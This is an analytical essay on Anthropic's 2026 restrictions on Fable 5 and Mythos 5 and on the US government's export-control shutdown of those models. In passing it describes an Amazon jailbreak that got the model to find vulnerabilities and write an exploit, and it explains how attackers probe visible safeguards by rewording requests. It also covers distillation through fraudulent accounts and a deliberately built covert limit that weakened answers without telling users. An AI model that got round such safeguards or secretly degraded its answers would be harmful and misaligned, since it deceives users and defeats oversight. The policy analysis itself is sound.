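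The case for restricting access has weakened since then. Attackers can now download Kimi K3.1 Pro, so blocking public access to an equally capable model prevents less harm than it did in the summer. Anthropic may still have good reason to restrict Mythos 5.2 if it is well ahead of the open-weight models. For models without that lead, Anthropic should justify any limits again.

The April restriction was also broader than the danger required, because it withheld the model even for ordinary programming. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 shows that a narrower approach was possible for a model of similar ability. Anthropic could reply that its safeguards were not ready, which is a reasonable defence of a nine-week delay. It is harder to defend public models that still block most security work six months after Fable 5's release.

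The Cyber Verification Program is a less restrictive alternative, but one of its rules looks too broad. A self-employed researcher who hunts for bugs with a company's permission can get only Defense Access, because Anthropic reserves Red Team Access for organisations. Proof of the company's permission would be more relevant to the risk than whether the applicant is an organisation, although organisations are easier to hold responsible than individuals.

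Danger best explains why, after 9 June, Anthropic sold Fable 5 to anyone but sold Mythos 5, the same model at the same price, only to vetted users. The motive for the April decision is less clear. A shortage of computers could have led Anthropic to the same choice, and the company probably welcomed the publicity and the attention of large customers. This suggests mixed motives rather than pretext. Internal messages showing that Anthropic had working safeguards in April and withheld the model anyway to please its partners would be evidence of pretext, but none have become public.

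## Why did Anthropic limit help with building rival models?

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it restricted the model's help with AI research as well as with hacking and biology. Anthropic didn't mention the AI research limit in its launch announcement, where it listed classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, and said it would tell users whenever one of them sent a request to a weaker model. It disclosed the limit on page 13 of the 319-page system card, a document in which a developer reports a model's test results and safeguards.

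Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted the passage, in which Anthropic said it would make Fable 5 less effective at "frontier LLM development", or work on the most advanced language models. Examples of this work were preparing data for a model's main training, spreading that training across many computers, and designing AI chips. Anthropic would not tell users when it was making Fable 5 less effective.

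### An apology within two days

Anthropic named three ways to weaken an answer without the user noticing: altering the request before it reached the model, adjusting the model's internal calculations, or retraining a small part of the model. It estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. If those organisations each sent an average amount of traffic, the limit would have weakened the answers to roughly 30 per cent of their requests. The real figure was probably lower, since AI developers tend to be heavy users.

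Protests began within hours. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, called the secrecy "appalling" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Behnam Neyshabur, who used to work at Anthropic, feared that the limit would hinder people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic had not aimed the limit at these researchers, but they could not have known if it affected them by mistake.

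Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that critics also worried a hidden limit would mislead academics who test models, by making Fable 5 look worse at AI research than it was. Outsiders need accurate results to judge how much such models speed up AI development, one of the dangers Anthropic cited as its reason for the limit.

Late on 10 June, Anthropic apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It kept the limit but made it visible. Requests that triggered it would now go to Claude Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user, and developers using the API would get a reason for each refusal. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the limit.

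Anthropic said it kept the limit secret because people can probe a visible safeguard, in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). If a notice appears whenever a request is blocked, an attacker can keep rewording the request until the notice goes away. The developer then has to block a wider range of requests, including more harmless ones, whereas a hidden limit can be narrower.

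Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, accepted this logic but thought the decision was a serious mistake. He argued that far more than 0.03 per cent of users would wonder whether Anthropic had tampered with their answers. He would have preferred a visible limit that affected ten times as many requests.

Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* incorrectly stated that Anthropic had not disclosed the limit in its documentation. The limit was also not a last-minute decision. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes early prototypes that made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, and interviews in which the company asked Claude models what they thought of the plan. The card also discusses the danger that a misaligned model might undermine research at other large AI developers, and Anthropic had deliberately built a mild version of that behavior.

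### Four reasons for one limit

Anthropic gave three reasons in the card. It worried about speeding up AI development as a whole, though it was unsure how severe that risk was. It was particularly worried about helping developers whose models were equally dangerous but had weaker safeguards. And its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, so a technical limit would stop the people most willing to break the rules.

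*After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a fourth reason, which an Anthropic spokesperson gave after the protests. The United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and in the software that gets the most out of them. Anthropic did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to erode that lead, for example by optimising their own chips.

A company could sincerely hold all four reasons, but each would justify a different restriction:

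| Reason | Who should face the limit | How the actual limit differs |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI development | Every leading developer, including Anthropic | Anthropic may still use the model |
| Rivals' weaker safeguards | Developers less careful than Anthropic | It also covers equally careful ones |
| Terms of service | Anyone building a competing model | It covers only some of the work involved |
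| US lead over adversaries | People working for those adversaries | It also covers Americans and allies |

Two of the reasons can conflict. If Anthropic slows down American competitors, it may reduce the US lead over China, unless Anthropic itself makes up the difference.

Changing reasons can be a sign of pretext, but the sign is weak here. Anthropic did not invent the concern about adversaries after the protests, since on launch day it had already defended its distillation classifier by referring to competing models in authoritarian countries. Its wording elsewhere is more revealing. One heading in the card calls the measures "competitive use safeguards". Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for software developers, says the company blocks some requests because they could enable cyber or biological harm. It explains the block on AI development by saying that the request could help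 build competing models, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict, and that entry doesn't mention safety.

The heading and the one-line explanation suggest that at least some of the staff thought of the limit as protection against competitors. They don't prove that the safety concern is false, and Anthropic had also stated the commercial rule openly in the card.

Another finding in the card seems to weaken the argument about pace. Anthropic looked for signs that AI had produced a sustained doubling in the speed of its own AI progress, and did not find them. It also judged that Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5, was not close to replacing its researchers. Mowshowitz noticed the tension. A model may help a competitor considerably without doubling its speed, and Anthropic could give that answer, but it did not estimate how much Fable 5 would help.

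### Should the leader stop first?

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group Fast.ai, thought Anthropic had its policy backwards. He argued that if AI is improving too fast, the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier research and let everyone else use it, because the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing.

A simple example shows how far this works. Suppose the leading developer's model rates 100 on some scale of ability and its follower's rates 90. Each developer improves by 6 points a year without the best available model and by 10 points with it. After two years, the results would be:

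| Who uses the best model for research | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 120 | 110 |
| Only the leader | 120 | 102 |
| Everyone except the leader | 112 | 110 |
| Nobody | 112 | 102 |

Howard is right that shutting out the follower does not slow the frontier, because the leader reaches 120 whether or not the follower can use its model. If Anthropic's main concern is the pace of the most advanced AI, it should start by limiting its own research. The card instead describes extensive internal use of Mythos 5 before its release.

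But Howard's plan would not stop the frontier from advancing either. The leader still has its staff and its older models, so it still improves. After two and a half years, the follower catches up at 115. If it overtakes, it has to stop using its own best model, while the old leader can use that model. If the two keep trading places, the frontier rises by about 8 points a year. With five developers it would rise by about 9, because only one of them is held back at a time. The frontier would rise most slowly if nobody used the best model, but that would require an agreement among competitors or a law.

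The best reply to Howard relies on Anthropic's concern about safeguards, not pace. His plan would bring the follower close to the frontier sooner, and the follower might be careless. The least careful company could also overtake a leader that held back alone. These are good reasons to keep a dangerous model from a careless developer, but not from a careful one. A lead also makes AI safer only if the leader uses the extra time for safety. Amodei did call for a slowdown three months later, but he wanted it to cover the whole industry.

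The size of the advantage also matters, but the numbers in the example are invented. Competitors whose requests Anthropic rerouted could still use Opus 4.8 or another company's model. On FrontierCode, a difficult programming test, Fable 5 scored 29.3 per cent, Opus 4.8 scored 13.4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 5.7. This suggests that Fable 5 would have been a real help in June, although the test covers fixing and extending ordinary software, not training a new model.

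### The objections of Ng and Ball

Andrew Ng, who used to lead the Google Brain research team, accepted that limits on hacking and biological weapons could be justified. He objected to the limit on AI development because the whole field, including Anthropic, had benefited from research that others published freely. Google Brain had helped publish the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. Ng asked readers to imagine Microsoft forbidding people to use its tools to write competing software. He thought Anthropic was using safety to hinder possible competitors.

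One reply is that Google chose to publish its research, and nobody who read it promised to share every later product. Also, selling competitors a model that can do much of the engineering is less like selling them a tool than lending them your staff, which few companies would do. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's wish not to help competitors legitimate for this reason, even if the motive is partly commercial. This is a good defence of Anthropic's right to refuse, but not of calling the refusal a safety measure, which was Ng's complaint.

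Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "shockingly hostile" to weaken answers secretly. He also thought the policy would make people more likely to believe that AI companies exaggerate danger to justify monopoly. WinBuzzer (2026) quotes him as saying that the policy could interest antitrust enforcers. Will Brown, of the AI company Prime Intellect, said it felt as if Anthropic was starting to "pull the ladder up".

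Anthropic's best answer to Ball is that it disclosed the policy itself and dropped the secrecy within two days. According to Mowshowitz, Ball gave it credit for that and regarded the other safeguards as crude but basically necessary. Anthropic was also acting alone, which antitrust law usually allows, and Fable 5 had strong competition when it came out. But making a competitor use a worse tool raises that competitor's costs, and Anthropic would benefit from that even if its fears were sincere.

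Ball's point about trust is harder to answer. A company that needs the public to believe its warnings about biological weapons loses credibility when it uses the same language to protect its market. Lambert complained in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that Anthropic had mixed reasonable safety policies with "market entrenchment tactics". He asked why it had not used a visible classifier for AI research, as it did for biology. After Anthropic adopted one, he praised the quick change but said it had not fully restored his trust.

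### Distillation

The limit on AI development covers requests for engineering help. Distillation is a different route to a rival model, in which a competitor uses Claude's answers as training data. Each question may look ordinary, so Anthropic has to look for patterns across many requests and accounts. Finding these patterns is one use of the customer data it keeps for 30 days for Fable 5 and similar models.

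Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude on an "industrial" scale. They had allegedly used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, or nearly 700 per account. Anthropic acknowledged that distillation is also a common and legitimate way for developers to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

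The figures are specific, but they come from Anthropic, which would benefit from action against the three companies. Lambert did not find the claims transparent enough to be fully believable. He suspected that the most valuable material was the model's step-by-step reasoning, and that Anthropic could not hide it completely without making Claude less intelligent. He had little sympathy for Anthropic's calls for government action if the Chinese companies had merely paid for ordinary answers in violation of the terms of service.

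Anthropic's safety argument is that distillation gives other models nearly the same abilities as the original, and those models may lack safeguards. This is plausible, especially if the new model is open-weight. Sending suspicious requests to a weaker model also makes sense, because a competitor gets worse training material while a user flagged by mistake still gets an answer. Anthropic is stricter about attempts to extract Claude's reasoning and blocks them without offering another model.

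It is less clear how much the blocks achieve. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with Mythos 5 in cybersecurity despite them. Either the blocks failed to prevent distillation or Moonshot didn't need much of it, and outsiders cannot tell which. The blocks may still have delayed Moonshot somewhat.

### Who owns the customer

Anthropic had long refused to serve users in China, citing "legal, regulatory, and security risks" (The Hacker News, 2026). In September 2025 it extended the ban to companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in regions it does not serve, wherever those companies operate. It argued that the Chinese government could force such companies to share data or help its intelligence services, and that the companies might use Claude to develop military technology. It also mentioned that they could compete with American and allied technology companies.

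The ownership rule closed a loophole that would have let a Chinese laboratory sign up through a subsidiary in Singapore. Anthropic also lost customers because of the rule, which is some evidence that it believed its security argument. But majority ownership is a rough measure of danger. A Singapore shop with a Chinese parent company can't use Claude to write advertisements, while an AI developer that is 49 per cent Chinese-owned passes the ownership test. The rule is also easiest to enforce against companies that describe their owners honestly. If Anthropic is right about the 24,000 accounts, others found ways around its regional restrictions.

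An exemption for low-risk uses would exclude fewer people, but Anthropic would have to check what each customer did with Claude. A fixed ownership threshold is much easier to apply, and customers can tell in advance whether they qualify.

### What other developers forbid

Anthropic told Fortune that bans on building competing models are standard in the industry. This is largely true of companies that sell access to closed models. In 2025, OpenAI's terms barred customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, and Google had a similar rule for developers using its Gemini models. Companies that release their models' weights have often been more permissive. From 2024, Meta let people use the output of its Llama 3.1 models to improve other models, as long as they put "Llama" in the new model's name. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence that allowed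 distillation.

These differences follow the companies' business interests quite closely. A company that sells access loses money if a customer copies its model, while a company that gives away the weights has already accepted copying. The bans also cover weak models, not just dangerous ones, so safety can't be the main reason for them. In June, Anthropic added a technical way to enforce its ban, starting with its most capable public model. That is what one would expect if danger was part of the reason, but it was also the model competitors would most want to use.

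### The limit today

The limit on AI development still applies to Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, it covers a "narrow set" of tasks, including software for training models across many computers, AI chip design, and low-level programs for certain "non-standard" chips. The restriction on non-standard chips fits the argument about foreign adversaries, who may have to rely on their own chips, though it could also affect an American start-up with an unusual chip design.

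Blocked requests now go to Opus 5, with a notice, although customers using the API have to turn this on. Anthropic charges for requests blocked because of AI development, even if the model produces no output, to discourage people from probing the classifier. It justifies the charge by saying false positives are rare in this category. In June it warned that making the limit visible would cause more false positives, so it has either improved the classifier or overestimated the problem.

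Switching models also has a small safety drawback. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the complete system behaved slightly worse on several measures when it fell back to older models, because those models were less well aligned, though they were also less capable of causing harm.

The hidden version of the limit was procedurally indefensible because users got no notice or reason and could not appeal a decision they did not know about. The visible version fixes most of this, since users can see each block and report mistakes.

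It is unclear how much risk the limit prevents. Anthropic has not published an estimate of how much faster a competitor would develop a dangerous model with Fable 5 than with Opus 5 or another company's model. OpenAI and Google can use their own models for the blocked tasks, so the limit probably affects them less than it affects start-ups and universities. There is a stronger case for keeping Fable 5 away from a laboratory with poor safeguards or a hostile government's chip designers, provided they cannot get equally good help elsewhere.

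Anthropic already gives vetted biologists and security workers looser limits, and it could narrow this restriction by doing the same for AI researchers whose safeguards an independent body had checked. Mowshowitz suggested a list of approved users as one alternative to hidden limits. An independent check would be expensive, and some competitors would not want to describe their research to anyone connected with Anthropic. The independent body could keep those details confidential and tell Anthropic only whether the applicant had passed.

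The evidence suggests mixed motives. Anthropic has a plausible safety concern, but it also forbids competing models in its terms, describes the limit to customers in commercial terms and exempts its own research. Offering access to competitors with good safeguards would help distinguish the two motives, because Anthropic would give up some of its commercial advantage without helping the careless developers it says it is worried about.

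## Why did the US government cut off access to new AI models in June 2026?

Anthropic chose its own limits on Fable 5. Three days after the release, the US Commerce Department imposed a much broader restriction, and by that night none of the company's customers could use the model. Officials said someone had found a way around the model's safeguards, and Anthropic replied that the discovery was minor. Two weeks later, the government asked OpenAI to hold back a new model as well. By August the government had rules for future releases, which it has refused to publish.

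### The order of 2 June

The government's official policy was much less restrictive. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns models that are unusually good at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models qualify. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The public may have to wait much longer, since the partners get the model first.

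Developers take part voluntarily, and the order disclaims any power to require a licence or prior approval. Just Security points out that Trump could not have created a licensing scheme without relying on an existing law or getting a new one from Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a major developer might decline to join a voluntary scheme, or that the review might be too short to find the risks. It adds that hackers could target the model details and threat data the government collects.

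Officials had until 1 August to write the framework, so there was no procedure to follow when Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). teiss' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites a similar source, who said the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its launch.

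### From a phone call to a shutdown

Some officials already distrusted Anthropic over who could use Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. SK Telecom, the company named in other reports, said there was no basis for linking it to China. The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

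Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak while testing Fable 5 and told Anthropic about it. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that other companies' models worried him too. At least five more companies called officials that evening and the next morning. Axios did not name them, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them competes with Anthropic.

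The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday, 12 June. An official told Axios that the government spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a "national security threat", with no further details.

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. It required the company, until further notice, to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. Foreigners living in the United States were exempt only if they were permanent residents. Anthropic could face criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Lutnick did not explain why the requirement was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on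 top AI models* (2026).

Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m. Officials may have wanted this. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government used export controls to try to block Fable 5 for Americans too. Officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw the model entirely before they turned to export law, which supports this reading. If it is right, the concern about foreigners was partly a pretext, although officials could still have sincerely feared the model.

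### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department had sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

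Lutnick relied on two powers. The first, from a 2018 law, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second lets the department require a licence when an export might reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it odd that Lutnick applied a rule about specific countries to the citizens of every country. He also did not explain what a foreign intelligence agency would use the models for.

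It is also doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. Fable 5's users receive its answers but not its weights. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it.

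The government's best argument is probably that a foreign developer can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting its answers, a technique called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay replies that software raises the same problem. Engineers can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet giving that version to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export.

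Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The department lifted the controls a week later.

### How serious was the flaw?

Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the vulnerability.

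Trump's adviser David Sacks defended the order the next day, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He argued that the safeguards separated a consumer product from the hacking abilities of Mythos, so a way around them had to be serious. He said that Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that this was inconsistent with Anthropic's reputation for caution. Sacks denied that the order was related to the government's earlier disputes with the company.

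Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It warned that if governments recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no developer could release anything.

Anthropic gave more evidence on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had all found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tested could reproduce the exploit. But Anthropic's first statement had mentioned only the vulnerabilities, not the exploit. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had a strong reason to make the problem sound minor.

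If Anthropic's tests are accurate, what Amazon's researchers obtained added almost no risk. But the researchers had still bypassed the safeguards, and officials were presumably more worried about what the next person to do so might obtain.

Anthropic says the researchers' jailbreak did not unlock the abilities specific to Mythos. The company sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which leaves a margin around the dangerous ones, and it says the jailbreak only got Fable 5 to answer requests inside that margin. The distinction is reasonable, though Anthropic decides where the margin ends.

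Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with it. The researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders ask every day. Anthropic gave her the report, but her opinion is still more informative than most because she had seen the evidence.

Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter that Alex Stamos organised against the restrictions, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* quotes their request that the government restrict AI only "to the minimal extent necessary" for public safety. CyberScoop reports that they also considered Mythos-class models "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic, however, describes Mythos 5 as better at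 this than any other model. Many of the signatories also wanted to use the models in their own work.

According to Anthropic, the government's own researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Fable 5's original and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If true, this would badly undermine the case for the order, but it is Anthropic's account. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the executive order.

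### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for its own foreign staff and for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter, in which he reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

Access to Mythos 5 returned first, even though it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. Mythos 5 users were easier to vet, and a power company defending its network is less likely to misuse Mythos 5 than an anonymous member of the public is to misuse a jailbroken Fable 5.

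The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which made the model slightly less useful. If Anthropic was right about the original flaw, the improvement in safety was small.

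Anthropic also promised the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and significant computing power. Some of these commitments could help prevent another dispute, but together they went well beyond fixing one jailbreak. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*), although the executive order had disclaimed any approval requirement. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, welcomed the outcome but saw the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" (quoted in Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models*).

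### OpenAI's turn

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that day that he had "bad news" and explained that the government had asked for a limited preview instead. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes him and notes that the government cleared a broad launch in July.

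| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government stepped in | Three days after release | Before release |
| How | An order, with penalties | A request |
| Who had access at first | No customers | A small group whose names OpenAI shared with the government |
| Time until the government cleared a general release | 18 days | About 12 days |

The request to OpenAI makes it harder to argue that the government cared only about punishing Anthropic, because that would not have required delaying a new product from Anthropic's main competitor. The government had just spent months fighting Anthropic in court over the supply-chain label, and some critics saw the June order as part of the same fight. Senator Mark Warner asked whether "objective national security concerns" were behind the order, according to CyberScoop.

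The GPT-5.6 case doesn't rule out that officials treated Anthropic more harshly. OpenAI kept control of its launch and didn't have to take a product away from paying customers. Officials can explain the difference if Amodei did refuse a reasonable request, but if Anthropic had only 90 minutes and no details, it hardly had a chance to cooperate. The GPT-5.6 request also came after two weeks of complaints about unequal treatment, so officials had a reason to look consistent, and OpenAI had seen what could happen to a company that refused.

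GPT-5.5 is a better test of equal treatment. It was already public in June, and Anthropic found that it could do everything in Amazon's report, but the government did not restrict it. An official told Axios that other models did not pass the bar that Mythos had set. That would be a good reason to treat them differently, because the abilities a jailbreak might release matter more than the few that Amazon's researchers saw. But the public does not know where the bar is or how GPT-5.5 scored.

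### Foreign users

The order was aimed at Anthropic's foreign customers, but Americans lost Fable 5 for the same 18 days because Anthropic could not check nationality. If it had been able to, a British hospital would still have lost access, while an American criminal who could prove citizenship would have kept it. Nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model, although it is somewhat relevant if the concern is foreign intelligence agencies.

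Foreign defenders also waited longer for Mythos 5. The 26 June approval covered American organisations that run or protect critical infrastructure. When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic was still negotiating access for the other members of Project Glasswing, including the foreign ones. Many of them had joined only that month.

In *American Government Takes Down Claude*, Mowshowitz quotes Dean Ball, who was baffled that an administration willing to sell advanced AI chips to China would keep Britain from using American models. The two policies are hard to reconcile if the aim is to keep powerful AI from hostile governments, since chips can train many models. But different officials may have made the two decisions.

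The order also gave other countries a reason to depend less on American companies, because it showed allies that they could lose a model overnight. RUSI notes that the European Commission had just announced a package to support European AI and cloud computing, and that British companies including BAE Systems were planning a "fully sovereign" model. Such projects take months to prepare, so the order cannot have caused them. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model that the US government cannot switch off.

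### The case for acting quickly

A government that waits for proof may act too late to prevent harm. If attackers had obtained Mythos 5's abilities through Fable 5, they could have found unknown flaws in important software within days, and they would still have known about those flaws after the safeguards were restored. No comparable open-weight model was available until November. One official told Axios that the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, perhaps for a few weeks.

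Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call." S&P Global (2026) reports that he also admitted other agencies had not reviewed the decision, but said the law did not require such a review for this kind of letter.

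Kessler's account is plausible if the NSA had wanted controls before the release, but in that case the jailbreak was not the whole reason. Officials have cited the jailbreak, Anthropic's attitude, the need to protect government systems and, according to Semafor, a suspicion that a group linked to China had used Mythos. These reasons are compatible, and different people gave them, so their variety is only weak evidence of pretext. Still, the differing explanations left Anthropic unsure what it had to fix. Anthropic said the White House never mentioned Chinese access when the two discussed the jailbreak.

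The need for speed does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Its vetted users already had the abilities that a jailbreak of Fable 5 might unlock, so a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards was no reason to cut off an American bank's access to Mythos 5. Suspected Chinese access would be a better reason, and it fits the power that Lutnick cited, but the government could have asked Anthropic to remove the suspected organisation, as the company says it had recently done.

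Officials could have required Anthropic to produce a new classifier for Fable 5 within a few days and suspended the model only if the company failed. That would have left the model online in the meantime, which might have been unacceptable if the danger was as grave as officials feared. A temporary suspension of Fable 5 alone is therefore much easier to defend than the order as a whole.

Lutnick set no end date and gave no conditions for lifting the order, so it lacked what makes a precautionary limit provisional. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked him for those conditions in a letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They also asked whether other public models had the same abilities and whether the department had tested them all against the same standard. The controls lasted only 18 days,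 which limited the damage, but Anthropic could not have known on 12 June that they would end so soon.

### A framework the public cannot read

An emergency could excuse some of the secrecy in June. But by August the government had had two months to prepare its framework for reviewing new models, and it chose to show the framework only to selected companies. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among the companies at a White House meeting about the framework on 4 August.

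Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". The framework leaves out open-weight models, so attackers can download a Chinese one while a closed American model of similar ability waits for review. Even if it had included them, a voluntary framework could have done little about Chinese developers.

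Axios reported in September that companies had seen a draft and suggested changes, but those briefed on the final version had to rely largely on memory. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* notes that companies outside the meetings may not volunteer for a review they know so little about. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports a fear that the government is quietly deciding who gets a head start. Any company that helped shape the rules has an advantage over one that cannot read them, even if nobody intended it.

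The scheme is also less voluntary than it sounds. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his department has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the executive order's process. Critics with very different politics, including Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute and Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article, have called the result licensing in practice. Conner accepts that the June action may have been legitimate, but thinks the government's secrecy and history of retaliation leave little reason to trust it.

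The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued for it. In September, the government released 132 pages, and the two sides agreed on a narrower request. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) said the pages revealed the framework only "very partly". On 30 October, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, including a seven-page framework dated 31 July (Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026)), citing exemptions for classified information, material that other laws protect, and internal deliberations. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* said the government had refused to produce key documents despite the September agreement. The framework was still secret as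 of early November.

In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis for the legal website Lawfare, listed basic points that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers, who has a copy of it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The government has a good reason to hide the hacking tests, because developers could train models to pass them and attackers could learn which targets worry the NSA. But it is hard to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing who makes the decision, how long it takes or how a company can appeal.

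Without the secret evidence, outsiders cannot estimate how much risk the June order prevented, check whether the government treated similar models alike, or tell whether Kessler's evaluation existed before Lutnick sent his letter. Someone with a security clearance could do all three, as a National Research Council committee did for encryption in the 1990s. The four House members who offered to arrange a classified meeting would need the date of the evaluation, the evidence of Chinese access, and the NSA's results for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5 on the same tests. If the two models had scored about the same, the government would have to explain why GPT-5.5 stayed on sale.

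## Would licences and limits on open models protect the public or the largest developers?

According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the White House specified that its framework does not restrict open models that are already public. Some officials had wanted to go much further. Open-weight models are the cheapest competition to the closed models OpenAI and Anthropic sell, so limiting them could protect those companies as well as the public. A licence could do the same if only the largest developers could afford to meet its conditions.

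### The charge of regulatory capture

In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license AI models above a certain level of capability. He added that the rules shouldn't slow down small companies or open-source projects, but critics thought a market leader was asking for a barrier to entry. By October, Andrew Ng was accusing large companies of spreading fear of human extinction because they didn't want to compete with open-source models.

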